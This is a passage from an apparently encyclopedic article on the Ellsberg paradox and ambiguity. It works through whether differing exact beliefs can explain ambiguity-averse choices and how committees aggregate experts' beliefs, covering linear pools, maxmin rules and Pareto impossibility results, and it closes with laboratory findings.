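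Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many of the arguments do not take the more recent models into account, that Ellsberg's urns are a poor example for showing why a reasonable person might respond to ambiguity, and that the models are useful for explaining economic behaviour whether or not they are rational. One such model is in *Recursive Smooth Ambiguity Preferences* (2009), where Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji extended the smooth model to choices over time in a dynamically consistent way. The agent values a plan backwards, from the last piece of news to the first, so that no stage conflicts with the next. This removes the reversals, but it also makes the value of a plan depend on the order in which the news arrives, even when the final payoffs are the same, so the trade-off that Siniscalchi describes remains in a different form.

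Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics about Ellsberg's choices and proposes that a rational agent should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. He argues that a robust choice depends on its context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that "the true probability" means anything in a theory where probabilities are personal, unless it means, as the mathematician Émile Borel suggested, the probability that all the best-informed people would agree on. On that reading, not knowing the true probability is a reason for caution only when somebody else knows more and may act against you. This is common outside the laboratory, where people who offer bets have often looked into the matter. So, they argue, a habit of avoiding unclear odds serves people well, and people apply it even to an urn that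 nobody is manipulating. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects, across several countries, ages and backgrounds, are misapplying a habit, and notes that some experiments have tried to control for it. The breadth of the pattern is a weak objection, because a habit that is useful nearly everywhere should be found in nearly everyone. The controlled experiments are better evidence, because if Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, people should stop avoiding the unknown urn once they are convinced that nobody knows more about it than they do.

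## What people with differing exact beliefs would choose

Suppose a group of people like Anna faces Ellsberg's two urns. Each person assigns one exact chance *p* to drawing red from the unknown urn, and *p* differs from person to person. The derivation of their choices is this reference's own and uses only arithmetic.

Each person takes whichever urn offers the better chance of winning:

- *p* below 1/2: known urn for red, unknown urn for black
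- *p* above 1/2: unknown urn for red, known urn for black
- *p* exactly 1/2: indifferent both times

So nobody strictly prefers the same urn for both colours.

Two people can still produce Ellsberg's pattern between them. If a researcher asks Anna, who is sure of 40% red, only about red, and a neighbour who is sure of 60% red only about black, both take the known urn. This is not a paradox, because the sure-thing principle assumes that one person makes both choices, as Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage*. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) warns more generally that choices pooled from many people can look irrational if a researcher treats them as one representative person's choices, simply because people's preferences differ. With Ellsberg's urns, though, pooling can produce only a limited amount of the pattern.

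### Asking different people about each colour

Suppose the researcher randomly splits a large group and asks one half about red and the other half about black. On the population view, the share choosing the known urn for red is the share of people with *p* below 1/2, and the share choosing it for black is the share with *p* above 1/2. Leaving ties aside, the two shares must add to 100%. They could be 50% and 50%, or 70% and 30% if most people think red is less likely than black, but they can't both be majorities.

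If 60% of each half choose the known urn, then about 60% of the whole group would choose it for red and about 60% for black, because the split was random. These percentages sum to 120%, so at least 20% of the group must prefer the known urn for both colours, even though the researcher never saw anyone make both choices. With 100 people in each half, the standard error of the sum is about 7 percentage points, so a sum of 120% would be hard to attribute to chance.

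A sum of 100% is much weaker evidence for the population view. The amount by which the sum exceeds 100% equals the share who would take the known urn twice minus the share who would take the unknown urn twice. If 30% of people avoid ambiguity and another 30% seek it, the sum is still 100%.

Asking each person both questions can distort the answers because of how experimenters usually pay subjects. They often ask for several decisions and pay for one chosen at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* explains that a subject may treat the decisions and the random selection as a single compound gamble. A subject who does so and chooses the unknown urn for both colours in effect holds Raiffa's coin bet, which wins half the time whatever the urn contains. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could therefore choose the unknown urn twice and feel safe. Asking each person only one question avoids this problem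 because there are no other decisions to combine it with.

### Letting the player pick the colour

A player with an exact belief who can choose the colour as well as the urn will bet on whichever colour seems more likely. Their chance of winning with the unknown urn is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is above 1/2 unless *p* is exactly 1/2. Anna would bet on black from the unknown urn and expect to win 60% of the time. On the population view, nearly everyone should therefore prefer the unknown urn. Ben and Clara, who value both colours at 40%, would still choose the known urn.

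Disagreement makes the unknown urn more attractive here. If people's beliefs about the chance of drawing a given colour are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, they expect, on average, a 60% chance of winning after choosing a colour. People who care only about average winnings would pay $10 on average to bet on the unknown urn instead of the known one.

Ellsberg deliberately never let his respondents choose both a colour and an urn. He noted in a footnote that they could then toss a coin to pick the colour, which might affect their choices. For someone who dislikes ambiguity, the coin toss would make the unknown urn only as good as the known one. Such a person might then choose either urn, which makes this test lenient towards the population view. If many people who can pick their colour still insist on the known urn, that counts strongly against the view. If they choose the unknown urn, the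 researcher can ask how much extra they would pay for it. A coin-tosser would pay nothing extra, while Anna would pay up to $10.

### Beliefs that change between questions

A defender of the population view might reply that people's beliefs are exact but can change between questions. Someone could think red has a 45% chance when answering the first question and a 55% chance when answering the second, and so choose the known urn both times.

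Let *q* be the chance that a person's belief is below 1/2 at the moment of a question, and suppose the belief changes independently from one question to the next. The person takes the known urn for red with chance *q* and for black with chance 1 − *q*. The chances of the two suspicious patterns are therefore:

- known urn twice: *q*(1 − *q*)
- unknown urn twice: (1 − *q*)*q*

These are always equal, and they reach their maximum of 1/4 when *q* is 1/2. In a group whose members have different values of *q*, the shares are also equal and at most 1/4. By comparison, *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites Oechssler and Roomets's review of 39 Ellsberg experiments, in which the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59%. The comparison is rough because an experimenter may label people ambiguity-averse based on one choice.

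The 25% ceiling assumes that beliefs at the two questions are independent. Both patterns become rarer if beliefs tend to persist from one question to the other, and more common if they tend to flip. The two patterns remain equally common as long as a belief is as likely to be below 1/2 at one question as at the other.

Equality fails if the question changes a player's belief, as it would if the player suspects that someone rigs the urn against whichever colour is at stake. But such a player has no single belief about the urn, so this defence gives up most of the population view.

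### Ruling out ties

A belief of exactly 1/2 might well be the most common one in the room, because nothing in the description of the unknown urn favours red or black. People who hold it are indifferent between the urns but still have to choose. If everyone held this belief and took the known urn because it was easier to picture, they would all take it in both bets, and the two shares would add up to 200%. They might take it even when free to pick a colour. The population view would then seem to fail every test above, although everyone in the room had an exact belief.

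The remedy is to make the known urn slightly worse, for example by having it always hold 49 balls of whichever colour the player bets on. A player with an exact belief then takes the known urn for red only if *p* is below 49%, and for black only if *p* is above 51%. Anyone in between takes the unknown urn both times. Ties can no longer lead anyone to take the known urn twice, so the share of players who take it for red and the share who take it for black can add up to at most 100%. If beliefs change independently between questions, choosing the known urn twice must be no more common than choosing the unknown urn twice. A player who is free to pick the colour should never choose the known urn.

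Raising the prize on the unknown urn from $100 to $102 has about the same effect for someone who cares only about average winnings. The premium should be small, because a large one would also lead people who mildly dislike ambiguity to choose the unknown urn. The smooth-model agent with the square-root curve values a $100 bet on the unknown urn at about $48.60, so they would still choose a known urn with 49 winning balls over it, but not one with 48.

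In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) describe an investor choosing among three assets, one with known odds and two with unknown odds. The investor buys more of the asset with known odds than of a cheaper one with unknown odds, and does so again when the two assets with unknown odds swap prices. No single set of probabilities fits both purchases, and tie-breaking can't explain them either.

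### One changeable person or many fixed ones

Economists have a body of theory for choices that look random to an outsider. The economist Jay Lu (2015), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, works out the version in which everyone has an exact belief. People share the same utility function, and the outsider sees only how often they choose each option. If μ is the distribution of beliefs, the rule is:

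share choosing option *f* = μ(beliefs under which *f* has the highest expected utility)

According to Lu, μ in this formula can describe either many people with different information, each choosing once, or one person who receives new private information before each choice. The formula is the same in both cases, so a 50% share for the known urn could mean that half the group chooses it or that one person chooses it half the time.

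The table compares invented groups. The last column gives the share of people who would repeat their answer if the researcher asked them about red again.

| Group | Known for red | Known for black | Known twice | Unknown twice | Same answer on red again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always sure of 40%, half always sure of 60% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone switches at random between 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
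| Half always avoid ambiguity, half always seek it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% avoid ambiguity, 40% sure of 40%, 40% sure of 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Three of the groups have identical shares for red and for black. Asking each person about both colours separates the groups. Repeating the question about red shows whether the variation lies within people or between them. It can't show whether a changeable person has unsteady beliefs or is careless, because someone who picks urns at random produces the same numbers as someone who switches between 40% and 60%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* also notes that a person's answers to the same problem may be correlated. Someone who remembers and repeats her last answer will look more settled than she is.

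Random-choice theory also shows how much researchers can learn by varying the odds. Lu's main tool is to offer people a choice between an option and an alternative, gradually make the alternative less valuable, and record how many people switch. With the urns, researchers can do this by changing the number of winning balls in the known urn. The share of people who prefer a known 40% chance to a bet on red is the share with *p* below 40%, and repeating this at every percentage gives the whole distribution of beliefs. Varying the odds also extends the test in which different people answer each question. For example, the share who prefer a known 40% chance to red and the share who prefer a known 60% chance to black must add up to 100%, and so must the average matching probabilities for red and black. In a group of people like Ben and Clara, the average matching probabilities add up to 80%.

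Lu's theory requires any two options to be tied for everybody or for nobody, which excludes a group where some people believe the probability is exactly 50% and others don't. Such a group is quite likely with Ellsberg's urns, so the small premium is still necessary.

### When the ranges vary too

*Random ambiguity* (Lu 2021) replaces each exact belief with a set of priors and assumes that everyone follows the maxmin rule. The sets vary, again either between people or within one person over time. Lu illustrates variation within one person with a hiring manager who interviews applicants in private and finds some harder to judge than others. The population view is the special case in which every set contains only one prior.

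This model shows what separate questions about red and black can miss. Imagine two groups, each divided into equal halves:

- In one group, half the people think the chance of red is between 30% and 70%, and half think it is between 45% and 55%.
- In the other group, half think it is between 30% and 55%, and half think it is between 45% and 70%.

People in the first group have ranges with the same midpoint but different widths, so they differ in how much ambiguity they perceive. People in the second have ranges of the same width but different midpoints, so they differ in where they think the chance lies. Yet in both groups, half the people match the red bet to a known 30% and half to a known 45%, and the same is true of black, so we can't distinguish the groups by asking about one colour at a time.

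Lu avoids this problem by tossing a coin before the draw to decide whether the player bets on red or black. In the model, an early toss provides no hedge, so a player values it at the average of the two bets. This average is 30% or 45% in the first group and 37.5% for everyone in the second. If offered a known 35% chance instead, half of the first group would take it, but nobody in the second would. Lu proves that such choices between a fixed payoff and a lottery over bets reveal the full distribution of sets. The proof relies on the disputed assumption that an early toss provides no hedge. Players who agree with Raiffa would value the toss at 50% in both groups, so the researcher would learn nothing from it.

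A researcher can instead record how the same people choose across several problems. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that such joint records always recover the distribution of preferences if they cover enough problems, though it calls observing all of them far-fetched. Under expected utility, the share of people choosing each option in each problem is enough. So a researcher who already knows that everyone has an exact belief can work out what those beliefs are without tracking individuals across problems, but she generally has to track them to find out whether the beliefs are exact.

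### What the population view can still explain

Outside the laboratory, people are usually not asked the second question. If 70% of savers decline to buy shares in a new company, or 70% of voters reject a reform, perhaps those 70% each have an exact, pessimistic estimate of its chances. On the population view, such estimates are enough to explain low average demand for uncertain things.

Differing exact beliefs also explain why a group switches gradually from the red bet to a known chance as that chance rises. If beliefs about red are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, a quarter of people prefer a known 40% chance to the red bet, half prefer a known 50% chance, and three quarters prefer a known 60% chance. A group of identical maxmin agents would switch all at once. But maxmin agents with different ranges, as in Lu's later model, would also switch gradually, so gradual switching doesn't favour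 either view.

The difference can matter to someone who wants to change what people choose. Lu mentions a regulator who sees how many investors choose a safe asset over an uncertain one and needs to know how ambiguity-averse they are. If the investors who stay out have exact beliefs, a guarantee that only narrows the range of possible odds, without improving anyone's best estimate, should not change their choices. The same guarantee could bring maxmin investors into the market by raising their worst case.

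## Groups that choose like one ambiguous agent

A committee or government makes one choice for everybody, whereas savers and investors each make their own. A central bank sets one interest rate, and a minister who has heard from several scientists adopts one policy. Whoever decides must turn several people's beliefs into one decision. The main rules for doing this have the same formulas as the single-agent models of ambiguity, so a group whose members all have exact beliefs can behave like one person whose beliefs are ambiguous.

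### Three experts and a chair

Three experts can replace the agent who thought the unknown urn held 30, 50 or 70 red balls. The first is sure that the chance of red is 30%, the second that it is 50%, and the third that it is 70%. They care only about average winnings, so they value a bet that pays 100 on red at 30, 50 and 70. A chair with no opinion of her own decides what each bet is worth to the group.

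| What the chair does | Single-agent model | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the valuations | Expected utility | 50 | 50 |
| Takes the lowest valuation | Maxmin | 30 | 30 |
| Puts 0.6 on the lowest and 0.4 on the highest | Alpha-maxmin | 46 | 46 |
| Averages the square roots, then squares | Smooth | about 48.6 | about 48.6 |
| Acts only if the experts are unanimous | Bewley | no ranking against 50 | no ranking against 50 |

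Each of these models starts with a list of expected utilities, one for each probability, and combines them into a value or a ranking. The arithmetic is the same whether the probabilities come from one person who is unsure or from three people who disagree.

A chair who goes by the lowest valuation picks the known urn when betting on red and again when betting on black, although none of her experts would prefer it both times. Her caution comes from the rule she uses and not from the disagreement alone, since a chair who averages the same three experts' valuations is indifferent between the urns.

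Voting rules differ in the same way. A committee that decides by majority can't strictly prefer the known urn for both colours, because people with exact beliefs can't form a majority for it both times. But if the committee already holds a bet on the known urn and gives it up only by unanimous consent, it will keep the known urn for either colour. If it starts with the unknown urn, it will keep that one. An outsider who sees only its decisions could take the committee for a person who dislikes ambiguity in one case and likes it in the other.

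### Unsure which expert to trust

Averaging has the oldest justification. Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a *linear pool*. A chair who maximises expected utility needs one if she wants to respect every preference that all the experts hold, whatever utility function they share. Suppose she put the chance of red at 75%, higher than any expert's estimate. All three experts would prefer a known 72% chance to the bet on red, and she would overrule them. She can't overrule them in this way if her estimate stays within the range of theirs.

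Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, suggest that the chair acts as if one expert has the true probability, and that each weight is the probability she gives to that expert being the one. The linear pool then averages over a second-order belief, which removes all ambiguity.

Their own theorem is about a chair who isn't sure what the weights should be. She could take the worst case over all the experts, but this ignores how many experts hold each view. Her range is 10% to 40% whether nine experts say 40% and one says 10%, or nine say 10% and one says 40%. Suppose instead she considers giving the dissenter between 5% and 20% of the weight. Her range is then 34% to 38.5% when the majority says 40%, and 11.5% to 16% when the majority says 10%.

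In general, she values an act by

*V*₀(*f*) = min over λ in Λ of Σ λᵢ*V*ᵢ(*f*)

where *V*ᵢ(*f*) is expert *i*'s valuation, λ is a list of weights that add up to 1, and Λ is the set of lists she is willing to consider. If Λ contains one list, this is a linear pool. If it contains every possible list, she takes the lowest valuation. With the three urn experts, a chair who insists on giving each of them at least 20% of the weight values both bets at 42.

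The experts may also be ambiguous, each following maxmin with a set of priors. The chair can combine their valuations or mix the priors from their full sets. She gets the same answer either way, because the worst mixture of priors is always a mixture of each expert's worst prior.

When the experts' own beliefs are ambiguous, respecting unanimity is not enough to produce this formula. Suppose one expert knows only that red is at least as likely as black, and another knows only that black is at least as likely as red. If they value each bet by its worst case, the first values the red bet at 50 and the black bet at 0, and the second does the reverse. A chair who always adopts the higher valuation never overrules a unanimous preference. But she values both bets at 50, as if she knew that the urn was evenly split, which neither expert knows.

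Crès and colleagues rule out this chair with an axiom they call *expert uncertainty aversion*. If every expert values an act at least as highly as the average of his values for some other acts, the chair must also value it at least as highly as the average of her own values for those acts. Each expert values one bet at 50 and the other at 0, so a sure 25 equals his average. The chair's values for the two bets average 50, which is more than the sure 25, so she violates the axiom.

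The theorem assumes that everyone has the same utility function and follows maxmin. The axiom then holds exactly when the chair uses the formula above for some closed and convex set Λ. The axiom implies unanimity, so her value for an act can depend only on the list of the experts' values. Since everyone follows maxmin, multiplying all the experts' values by a positive number multiplies hers by the same number, and adding a constant to theirs adds it to hers. The axiom also makes her value a concave function of theirs. At any point, a concave function equals the lowest of the flat surfaces that touch it from above. Because of the multiplying and adding properties, each of these surfaces is a weighted average of the experts' values, and Λ is the set of these weightings.

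In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, Hill (2012) reaches the same formula without the extra axiom. Hill requires a rule that works for any experts the chair might meet, and assumes that her value for an act depends only on their values for that act. Unanimity is then sufficient, and the set Λ is unique. The result holds because the rule must also cover experts with exact beliefs, for whom an equal mixture of two acts is worth the average of their values. A maxmin chair never ranks a mixture of two equally good acts below either of them, so she has to be as cautious about experts as she is about urns. A chair who adopts the higher valuation violates this requirement. If one expert is certain of red and another is certain of black, she values each bet at 100 but their mixture at 50.

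The proof needs at least three states of the world. With only two, the chair could instead take the midpoint between the lowest and highest valuations and still be a maxmin agent. So Hill's theorem covers Ellsberg's three-colour urn but not a single draw from the two-colour one.

As Crès and colleagues point out, Λ may reflect both how reliable the chair thinks the experts are and how much she dislikes uncertainty. We can't separate the two by looking at her choices, just as we couldn't separate perceived ambiguity from ambiguity attitude by looking at Ben's and Clara's.

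### How much ambiguity can disagreement justify?

Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, study a society that follows maxmin and whose members have exact beliefs and their own utility functions. They give two conditions for when society must go along with its members' agreement. Both hold exactly when society's utility is a weighted average of the members' utilities and every prior in its set is a weighted average of the members' priors. With the three urn experts, society's range could be 30% to 70% or any range within that, but not 25% to 75%. A society that thought 25% possible would prefer a known 28% chance to the bet on red, even though all the experts value that bet at 30 or more.

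If the experts all agreed on 50%, society would have to agree too, so disagreement is society's only source of ambiguity. The single-agent formulas come no closer than this to the population view. But the conditions also allow society to adopt a single average of its members' priors, in which case it sees no ambiguity. Alon and Gayer separately treat the case where society rules out none of its members' beliefs.

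The smooth model has a similar foundation. *Smooth aggregation of Bayesian experts* (Stanca, 2021) keeps exact beliefs and respect for unanimity, but doesn't assume that society maximises expected utility. Because society respects unanimity, its value for an act depends only on the members' expected utilities. Another axiom, which relates society's preference to its members', makes that value a sum with a separate term for each member. Adding aversion to ambiguity gives a rule that resembles the smooth model, so a pessimist's low valuation lowers the total more than an optimist's high one raises it.

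Stanca also applies the framework to inequality. If the members receive different things, the model's concave function lowers the value of any plan that gives some of them poor prospects, even if everybody knows the odds. A low term in the sum could therefore mean either that one expert is pessimistic about a shared prize or that one citizen stands to get very little. In a single person's smooth model, it can only mean that the person would do badly under one of the probabilities.

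### A committee in the head

Some philosophers have reversed the comparison and described one person as a group. Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a rational person's state of belief can be a set of probabilities. Bas van Fraassen called such a set a *representor*. James Joyce compared it to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion about everything. The person believes that rain is more likely than snow if all the members do, and has no settled view on anything they disagree about.

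Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, give axioms for judgements of relative likelihood that can leave some pairs of events unranked. A person who satisfies the axioms considers one event at least as likely as another exactly when all the priors in some set agree. Alon and Lehrer note that unranked pairs arise naturally both under ambiguity and when individuals' beliefs differ, and their theorem applies equally to both cases.

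A committee that ranks options only when all its members agree can't always choose. Levi therefore called an option admissible if at least one member ranks it best. For a bet on red, the member who gives red a 30% chance in the unknown urn prefers the known urn, and the member who gives it 70% prefers the unknown one, so both urns are admissible. A person can then choose the admissible option with the best worst case, which is the known urn for both colours.

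Thinking of a person as a committee makes it easier to see how someone could have reasonable but incomplete beliefs. It doesn't show that anything like a vote takes place in a person's mind, and the committee's members differ from real people in several ways that affect what the group should do.

### What people can do and priors can't

People who disagree can bet with each other. If the 70% expert pays the 30% expert 50 for a ticket worth 100 if the ball is red, each expects to gain 20. Clara also has both high and low probabilities in mind, but she couldn't gain from this bet because she would be on both sides of it.

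People can also learn separately. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) discusses the problem of *complementary ignorance*, in which people agree only because each lacks what another knows. Suppose a ball is red, black or yellow, with equal chances. One person learns that it isn't red, and another learns that it isn't black. Both now think yellow has a 50% chance, and any linear pool of their beliefs gives the same figure. If they shared what they had learned, they would realise that the ball must be yellow. This problem can't arise among the priors in one person's head, because they all rest on the same evidence.

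Averaging can go wrong even if everyone hears the same news. Give equal weight to these two experts:

| | Red | Black | Yellow | Red, after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| The other expert | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 35% | 15% | 50% | 62.5% or 70% |

If the chair averages the experts' new opinions, she gets 62.5%. If she averages their old opinions and then updates by Bayes' rule, she gets 70%. A single person who began by thinking the two rows equally likely to be right would also get 70%. "Not yellow" had an 80% chance in one row and a 20% chance in the other, so the news raises the first row's weight from 50% to 80%. The chair gets 62.5% when she averages the new opinions because she keeps both weights at 50%.

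Pivato and Tchouante credit Franz Dietrich with a 2021 result that uses a weighted *geometric* average, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This average gives red about 63.4% here, whether the chair averages before or after the news. It also gives the right answer for the ball that must be yellow, because any colour that an expert has ruled out gets a probability of zero.

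### When people want different things

The most serious difference is that a group's decision affects separate people. Clara's priors are all about what will happen to her, but the members of a society may want different things, and a policy may help some and harm others.

Suppose Dora and Emil can keep 60 each or give up the money for a plan. The plan pays Dora 100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red, and pays Emil 100 if it is black. Dora is sure that red has a 70% chance, and Emil is sure that black does. Each values the plan at 70, so they both prefer it. But the plan always pays 100 in total, which is less than the 120 they could have kept. A planner who cares equally about both should reject it whatever she believes about the urn.

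The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. Dora and Emil agree on the plan because their disagreement about which colour is good cancels out their disagreement about which colour is likely.

Spurious unanimity underlies an impossibility result that Mongin published in 1995, following work by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser. The result assumes that the planner and everyone in society maximise subjective expected utility. It also assumes that tastes vary enough for each person to have a preference between two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between. If the planner follows the *Pareto principle*, going along with any preference that everyone shares, she can give weight only to people who have the same beliefs as each other. If no two people have the same beliefs, she must follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

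To see why, consider bets with prizes that only Dora cares about. Everyone else is indifferent, so if the planner gives any weight to Dora's preferences, the planner must rank these bets as Dora does, using a 70% chance of red. If the planner also gives weight to Emil's preferences, she must use his 30% for bets with prizes that only he cares about. But the planner has just one probability of red, so she can't give weight to both.

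In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that the planner must respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter. This excludes Dora and Emil's plan and leads to a weighted sum of utilities and a linear pool of beliefs. But it doesn't exclude complementary ignorance. The two people who give yellow a 50% chance agree on its probability, so the planner would have to respect their agreement on bets on whether the ball is yellow, even though it is certain to be yellow.

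Pivato and Tchouante avoid this by separating whose interests count from what is true. To weigh interests, they use events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. Two forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both will give its tenth decimal digit about a one in ten chance of being a 7. A planner who respects unanimity about bets on finer and finer digits must use a weighted sum of people's utilities, but she may believe anything about the temperature. Her beliefs are restricted by a separate principle, which covers only choices between acts with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. Her set of priors must then lie within the range that the members' priors span.

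Ambiguity on its own doesn't stop the full Pareto principle from leading to dictatorship. Pivato and Tchouante report a 2021 result by Takashi Hayashi that the principle has this effect if everyone follows maxmin, even when they all have the same set of priors.

### Planners who commit to less

Perhaps the planner fails only because she must settle on one probability. In 2016, Eric Danan and co-authors studied the case where the planner and the members all follow Bewley's rule, so each ranks two policies only when all of their own priors agree. The planner can then count everyone if the members share at least one prior, and her own priors must come from the shared ones. Dora and Emil each have a single prior, and the two differ, so she still can't count them both.

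Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, gives the planner even more freedom. In Bewley's model, a probability is either in the set or out of it. Nakamura lets plausibility vary by degrees, with a penalty *c*(*p*) that is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The agent considers *f* at least as good as *g* if

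E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*p*) ≥ E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every *p*

A probability with a large penalty can rarely stop the agent from preferring *f*. These preferences may be incomplete or even intransitive. If they are intransitive, the agent can rank *f* above *g* and *g* above *h* without ranking *f* above *h*.

Even so, the impossibility returns, because under the Pareto principle and with varied tastes, the planner's most plausible probabilities must also be most plausible for everyone she counts. Suppose Dora and Emil both take all chances of red between 30% and 70% seriously, but Dora finds 50% the most plausible and Emil finds 51% the most plausible. The planner must ignore one of them, although their beliefs are almost the same. The proof is that if the planner took some probability more seriously than Dora does, after allowing for Dora's weight, there would be an act that Dora accepts, that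 nobody else cares about, and that the planner refuses, which would violate the Pareto principle. Nakamura notes that in a related class of models, a shared most plausible probability also removes people's reasons to bet with each other.

Nakamura's planner drops most of the requirements of expected utility and still can't take everyone's preferences into account. This suggests that the problem comes from the Pareto principle, which treats Dora and Emil's agreement about their plan as if it were real.

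In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study people who decline to judge. The usual Pareto principle doesn't cover them, because it applies only when everybody has a preference. Under the *dual Pareto principle*, if nobody considers *f* at least as good as *g*, society shouldn't either. This principle leads to a more severe impossibility result.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with a status quo that is worth 0 to each of them. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think that the chance of state A is somewhere between 20% and 80%. The reform is worth 10 to Ann if the chance is 80% and 10 to Bob if it is 20%, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. By the dual principle, society can't say this either. But the reform's payoffs to Ann and Bob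 add up to −40 in either state, so a planner who weights them equally must prefer the status quo.

Ann and Bob have the same set of priors, but their agreement is spurious because each relies on a different prior in that set. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes vary, a planner who follows the dual principle can take more than one person into account only if those people share a single exact prior.

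The result is more useful when the principle covers only choices on which people's tastes agree. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worth having only if the chance of A is at least 70%. Ann thinks the chance is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. The usual Pareto principle, restricted in the same way, still lets society adopt 80% as its only prior and endorse the reform. The dual principle rules this out by requiring society to have at least one prior between 30% and 60%.

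In general, if you pick one prior from each person's set, society's set must contain some weighted average of those priors. It must therefore contain every prior that all members consider possible. If society also follows the usual principle for choices on which tastes agree, a society whose members all have Clara's set must have exactly that set too. But for the three urn experts, the two principles together allow any set of priors between 30% and 70%, including a single number, so they don't settle whether a group with exact beliefs ought to treat its disagreement as ambiguity.

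In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who fears that all of the members' beliefs may be somewhat wrong. She also guards against probabilities outside her chosen set, but they affect her less the further they are from it. Mudekereza finds that this planner adopts a single belief from one member's set instead of combining the members' beliefs.

That conclusion depends on how she chooses her set. From all the sets within the members' range, she picks the one that makes her best policy look best. If she could bet on either colour of the unknown urn, she would side with the 30% expert or the 70% expert, because each gives one colour a 70% chance of being drawn, while the 50% expert gives both colours only 50%. This is an odd way for a cautious person to form beliefs. Mudekereza also shows that making her use the whole range wouldn't help. Her worst case is always one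 of the members' own beliefs, so adding averages of those beliefs changes none of her valuations. Combining beliefs becomes possible again when tastes are varied, the planner follows a stronger Pareto principle, and the members' sets have a suitable shape and just touch. The point where they meet is then a weighted average of the members' best guesses.

### Agreement between people who know different things

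Spurious unanimity can occur even when people want the same thing. In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) describes two central bank committee members considering an interest rate rise. They want to know whether the harm to both the labour market and real estate would be limited. Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate.

| Chance of limited harm to | Labour market | Real estate | Both |
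|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Hill's rule, with more weight on each specialist's own subject | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Both members estimate 9%, so every linear pool of their estimates is also 9%. But Laura's estimate is low because she is pessimistic about real estate, which Ray knows more about, and Ray's is low because he is pessimistic about the labour market, which is Laura's specialty. If the committee trusted each specialist on their own subject, its estimate would be much higher.

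The pool also introduces an opinion that neither of them holds. Laura and Ray both treat the two sectors as independent, so each puts the chance of good news about both at 9% (90% of 10%). The pool keeps that 9% but gives each sector a 50% chance, and independence would then require 25%. The pool therefore implies that good news about one sector makes good news about the other less likely. This is also awkward for Levi's version of the committee in the head, because he required a person's set of probabilities to include every weighted average of its members.

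Hill's alternative rule combines members' confidence as well as their beliefs. Each member has a best guess, surrounded by wider and wider sets of probabilities. The wider the set, the fewer judgements hold throughout it, and the more confident the member is in those that do. To find a compromise, each member sets aside the judgements they are least confident in until the rest are consistent with the other members'. Several compromises may be possible, and the group accepts a judgement at a given level of confidence if it holds in all the compromises relevant to that level. This principle replaces the usual Pareto principle, under which the group must accept any single comparison that everyone agrees on. Hill proves that it characterises the rule when combined with two supporting conditions.

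In the simplest version, each member scores every probability by how far it is from their beliefs, and the group's best guess is the one with the lowest average score. Squared distance from each member's best guess gives a linear pool, and another common measure gives the geometric average. These standard rules are special cases that assume each member is equally confident about every subject. In the last row of the table, Laura has three quarters of the weight on the labour market and Ray has three quarters on real estate, while neither has much confidence in the figure for both. The group arrives at 70% for each sector, and since two events with 70% chances must occur together at least 40% of the time, it has to give up the 9% chance of both that Laura and Ray agreed on.

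The group can also use the same scores to be cautious. It can rely on its best guess for small decisions, but for large ones consider every probability whose score is low enough and judge each option by the worst of them. With squared distances, the three urn experts' best guess is 50%, so the chair is indifferent between the urns for a small bet. If higher stakes led her to consider everything from 40% to 60%, she would value both colours as Clara does and prefer the known urn.

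The rule requires much more information than a linear pool does, because somebody has to specify how confident each member is about each subject and how to combine those levels of confidence. If the confidence is the members' own and Laura is unsure of her 10% for real estate, she isn't quite like Anna, because part of the ambiguity is already in her own head. But Hill also allows the confidence to belong to whoever combines the reports, in which case Laura and Ray could have exact beliefs and no doubts about them. The committee would make the same decision either way, so the only way to find out which is true would be to see how Laura bets on her own.

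## Laboratory tests of individual choices

Ellsberg never counted the answers he got at seminars, but experimenters have since run his bets with real prizes. On average, slightly more than half of the subjects in Oechssler and Roomets's review were ambiguity averse, according to Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*. The effect is also fairly large. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) report in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* that, across earlier two-urn experiments, people valued the unknown urn below the known one by about 14% of the average payoff. Risk aversion lowered the value people placed on the known urn by about 17%.

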